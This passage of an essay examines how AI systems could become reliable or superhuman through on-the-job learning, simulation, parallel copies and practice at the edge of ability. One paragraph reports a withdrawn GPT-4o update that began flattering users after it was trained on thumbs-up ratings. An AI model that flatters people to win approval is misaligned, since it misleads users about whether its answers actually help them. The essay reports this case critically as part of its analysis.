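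All of these robots were learning tasks that most adults can do. Their results support the middle view of how a system becomes reliable, but they are weak evidence of how it would surpass the best humans. Ace, which Sony AI improved with data from matches against stronger players, is better evidence of that.

### Language models on the job

A deployed language model usually learns much less from its work than these robots do. It can use the information in its context, including notes from earlier sessions, but its weights normally stay the same until the company releases a new version. Levine describes this as a flywheel with people in the loop, because staff look at what the model does and then change it. He thinks the process can be automated, and that the hard part is getting a reliable training signal from ordinary use. A wrong answer is harder to spot than a badly folded shirt, and the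 person who receives it may never find out it was wrong.

In September 2025, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported that several times a day it was retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The reward was based on whether people accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suggesting edits is a narrow task, and few jobs provide feedback that quickly, hundreds of millions of times a day.

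Training on user feedback can also teach a model the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter people. The company later said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Although this feedback came from real use, it measured whether people liked an answer more than whether the answer helped them.

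Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that companies can't avoid the problem by training every skill in advance. He describes a dinner with a biologist who spends part of her time checking whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said that a model could easily learn this. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a training programme for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for its next small task, whereas human workers are valuable because they pick up such tasks from a few remarks and some experience. He expects human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years.

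Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replies that language models could transform the economy without this ability, because people would rearrange work around what the models can do. He may well be right about their usefulness, but rearranging the work doesn't give a model the local knowledge that a superhuman biologist in that laboratory would need.

### Perfecting a learner without real jobs

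If the laboratory's product is a fast learner, the developer needs to know which learning method is best. Reed doubts anyone could find out without testing on varied real problems. He points out that such problems tested human learning as it evolved.

One reply is that varied simulated problems may replace real practice. Policies with memory can learn in simulation how to adapt, and then adapt to real conditions within seconds. In 2021, researchers in California and Pennsylvania trained a four-legged robot entirely in simulation to judge its load and footing from the last half-second of its movements. It then walked over sand and mud with no further training. OpenAI's cube-turning network behaved similarly. When the researchers wiped its memory partway through a simulated run, it slowed down, then recovered its speed over the next few turns.

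A little real experience can be enough if the policy has already done the slow learning in simulation and only has to identify which world it is in. Suppose training has prepared it for 1,000 possible worlds, and each real trial gives a yes-or-no result that rules out half of those remaining. Ten trials identify the right one, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

This works if the real world is close to one of the 1,000. The reply is strong for walking because an engineer can list the ways loads and surfaces vary, but offices differ in ways nobody has listed, such as which manager has to agree before anything happens. A method that looked best across thousands of simulated offices might be good mainly at learning whatever the simulations' designers thought to vary.

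Still, answering Reed's objection requires a variety of jobs more than a large number of them. Suppose one learning method does better than another on 60% of jobs. A trial on about 200 varied jobs would usually detect the difference, even if the developer had designed both methods entirely in simulation. An AI company could arrange that many jobs without deploying its systems throughout the economy, though the results for some jobs could take years.

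### What ten thousand copies can and can't speed up

Sutskever thinks very rapid growth is possible once many fast learners are at work, but he thinks its speed is hard to predict because the world is big and parts of it move at different speeds.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a system. If each trial takes a day and no trial depends on another, the copies can complete 10,000 trials in a day, which would take a single copy about 27 years. But if each trial takes a year and can't be designed until the previous one is finished, ten trials take ten years, however many copies there are. Faster thinking would shorten only the time between getting a result and designing the next trial.

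Copies can sometimes save time by trying several designs before anyone knows which will be needed. Suppose a product has ten design choices with ten options each, and a year's trial shows whether the choices made so far are right. Ten copies can settle one choice a year, so they take ten years. Ten thousand copies can try all 10,000 combinations of four choices at once, so they settle four choices a year and finish in the third. Finishing in two years would take 100,000 copies, and finishing in one would take ten billion, each with its own product to test. The method fails if no one could think of the second year's options without seeing the first year's results.

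Parallel copies therefore help most with work that gives quick, separate results, such as packing boxes or answering customers. Wang and colleagues' robots fitted 60 hours of practice into four hours. Copies also help with rare events. If a situation arises once in a million miles, a typical American might meet it about once in a lifetime of driving. Waymo's cars drive 4 million miles a week, so they should meet it about four times a week, and all of them can learn from it.

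Running many copies of an AI helps much less when the outcome itself takes time to appear, as with a patient's decline or the effects of a company's reorganisation. An earlier measure of success would help, but only if it reliably predicts the outcome. Several Alzheimer's drugs have reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, without clearly slowing the disease. Copies can also interfere with each other's tests. If a thousand of them test pricing strategies in one town, they change the market they are trying to measure.

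Even where copies help, Patel expects diminishing returns. He thinks the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts the millionth would encounter anything important that the others had missed. He suggests the gains may follow a power law in the number of copies. For example, if errors halved with each tenfold increase in copies, going from one copy to 1,000 would cut errors to an eighth, and cutting them to an eighth again would take a million copies.

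### Failing at the edge of ability

A system learns most from tasks it often gets wrong. In *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), Levine says robots should work on tasks just beyond what they can already do, in what child psychologists call the zone of proximal development. He thinks a model learns little more from some repetitive tasks after a few hours.

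Information theory supports him. If a system succeeds with probability p, learning whether it succeeded provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p is 50% and only about 0.08 when p is 99%. A system that almost always succeeds needs about twelve times as many attempts to learn as much from its results, although one that can also see how each attempt went will learn more than this from every attempt.

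Juggins, who argues that superintelligent systems will make mistakes, uses the term "incompetence gap" for the distance between what a system attempts and what it can do reliably. A system that has to practise in the world learns by working inside this gap, which moves to harder tasks as the system improves. If it always works on tasks that it fails one time in five, it will fail 2,000 times in 10,000 attempts, whether it is folding shirts or managing power stations. Getting better doesn't reduce the number of failures if the system keeps moving to harder tasks, and harder tasks usually have higher stakes.

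Levine's optimism about robots depends on the stakes being low. Parents let a child wash dishes unsupervised because a broken plate doesn't matter much, but they wouldn't let a teenager learn to drive alone. He expects common sense to help, since a model trained on text about slippery floors doesn't have to fall to learn about them. Practice in simulation would also reduce the need for real mistakes. People can also limit a system to tasks where mistakes are reversible, but it will then get less practice at other tasks, and competitors may be less willing to hold back.

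In his interview with Sutskever, Patel said that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became so reliable mostly because people used them, noticed what went wrong and fixed it. That is a good reason to deploy AI systems gradually. But the aviation industry survived each crash and could learn from it. The same approach is much riskier for an AI system whose first serious failure might be large enough to prevent a second attempt.

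### Tasks that nobody can practise

Some tasks are too dangerous to practice for real, though sometimes there is a harmless substitute. In 2022 NASA rehearsed deflecting an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into one that posed no danger and measuring how its orbit changed. Averting a nuclear war has no such substitute, because a crisis is dangerous when the leaders involved believe it is real. Advisers can rehearse the whole task only in war games and other simulations.

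They are also hard to correct. There have been few nuclear crises to check a simulator against, and the people in charge may not know the most important facts. In October 1962, the Soviet Union already had nuclear warheads in Cuba for short-range weapons, which it could have used against an invasion. American officials only learned this about thirty years later. A simulator built from what they knew at the time would have made invading look much safer than it was. Real outcomes are also hard to learn from, because if no war follows, nobody can be sure that the advice prevented it.

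A superhuman adviser is still possible. The people it would have to outdo have never practised averting a nuclear war either, and a system could practise parts of the work, such as negotiating or judging intelligence reports, in real disputes where less is at stake. Like every president, it would still face the whole task for the first time in a real crisis.
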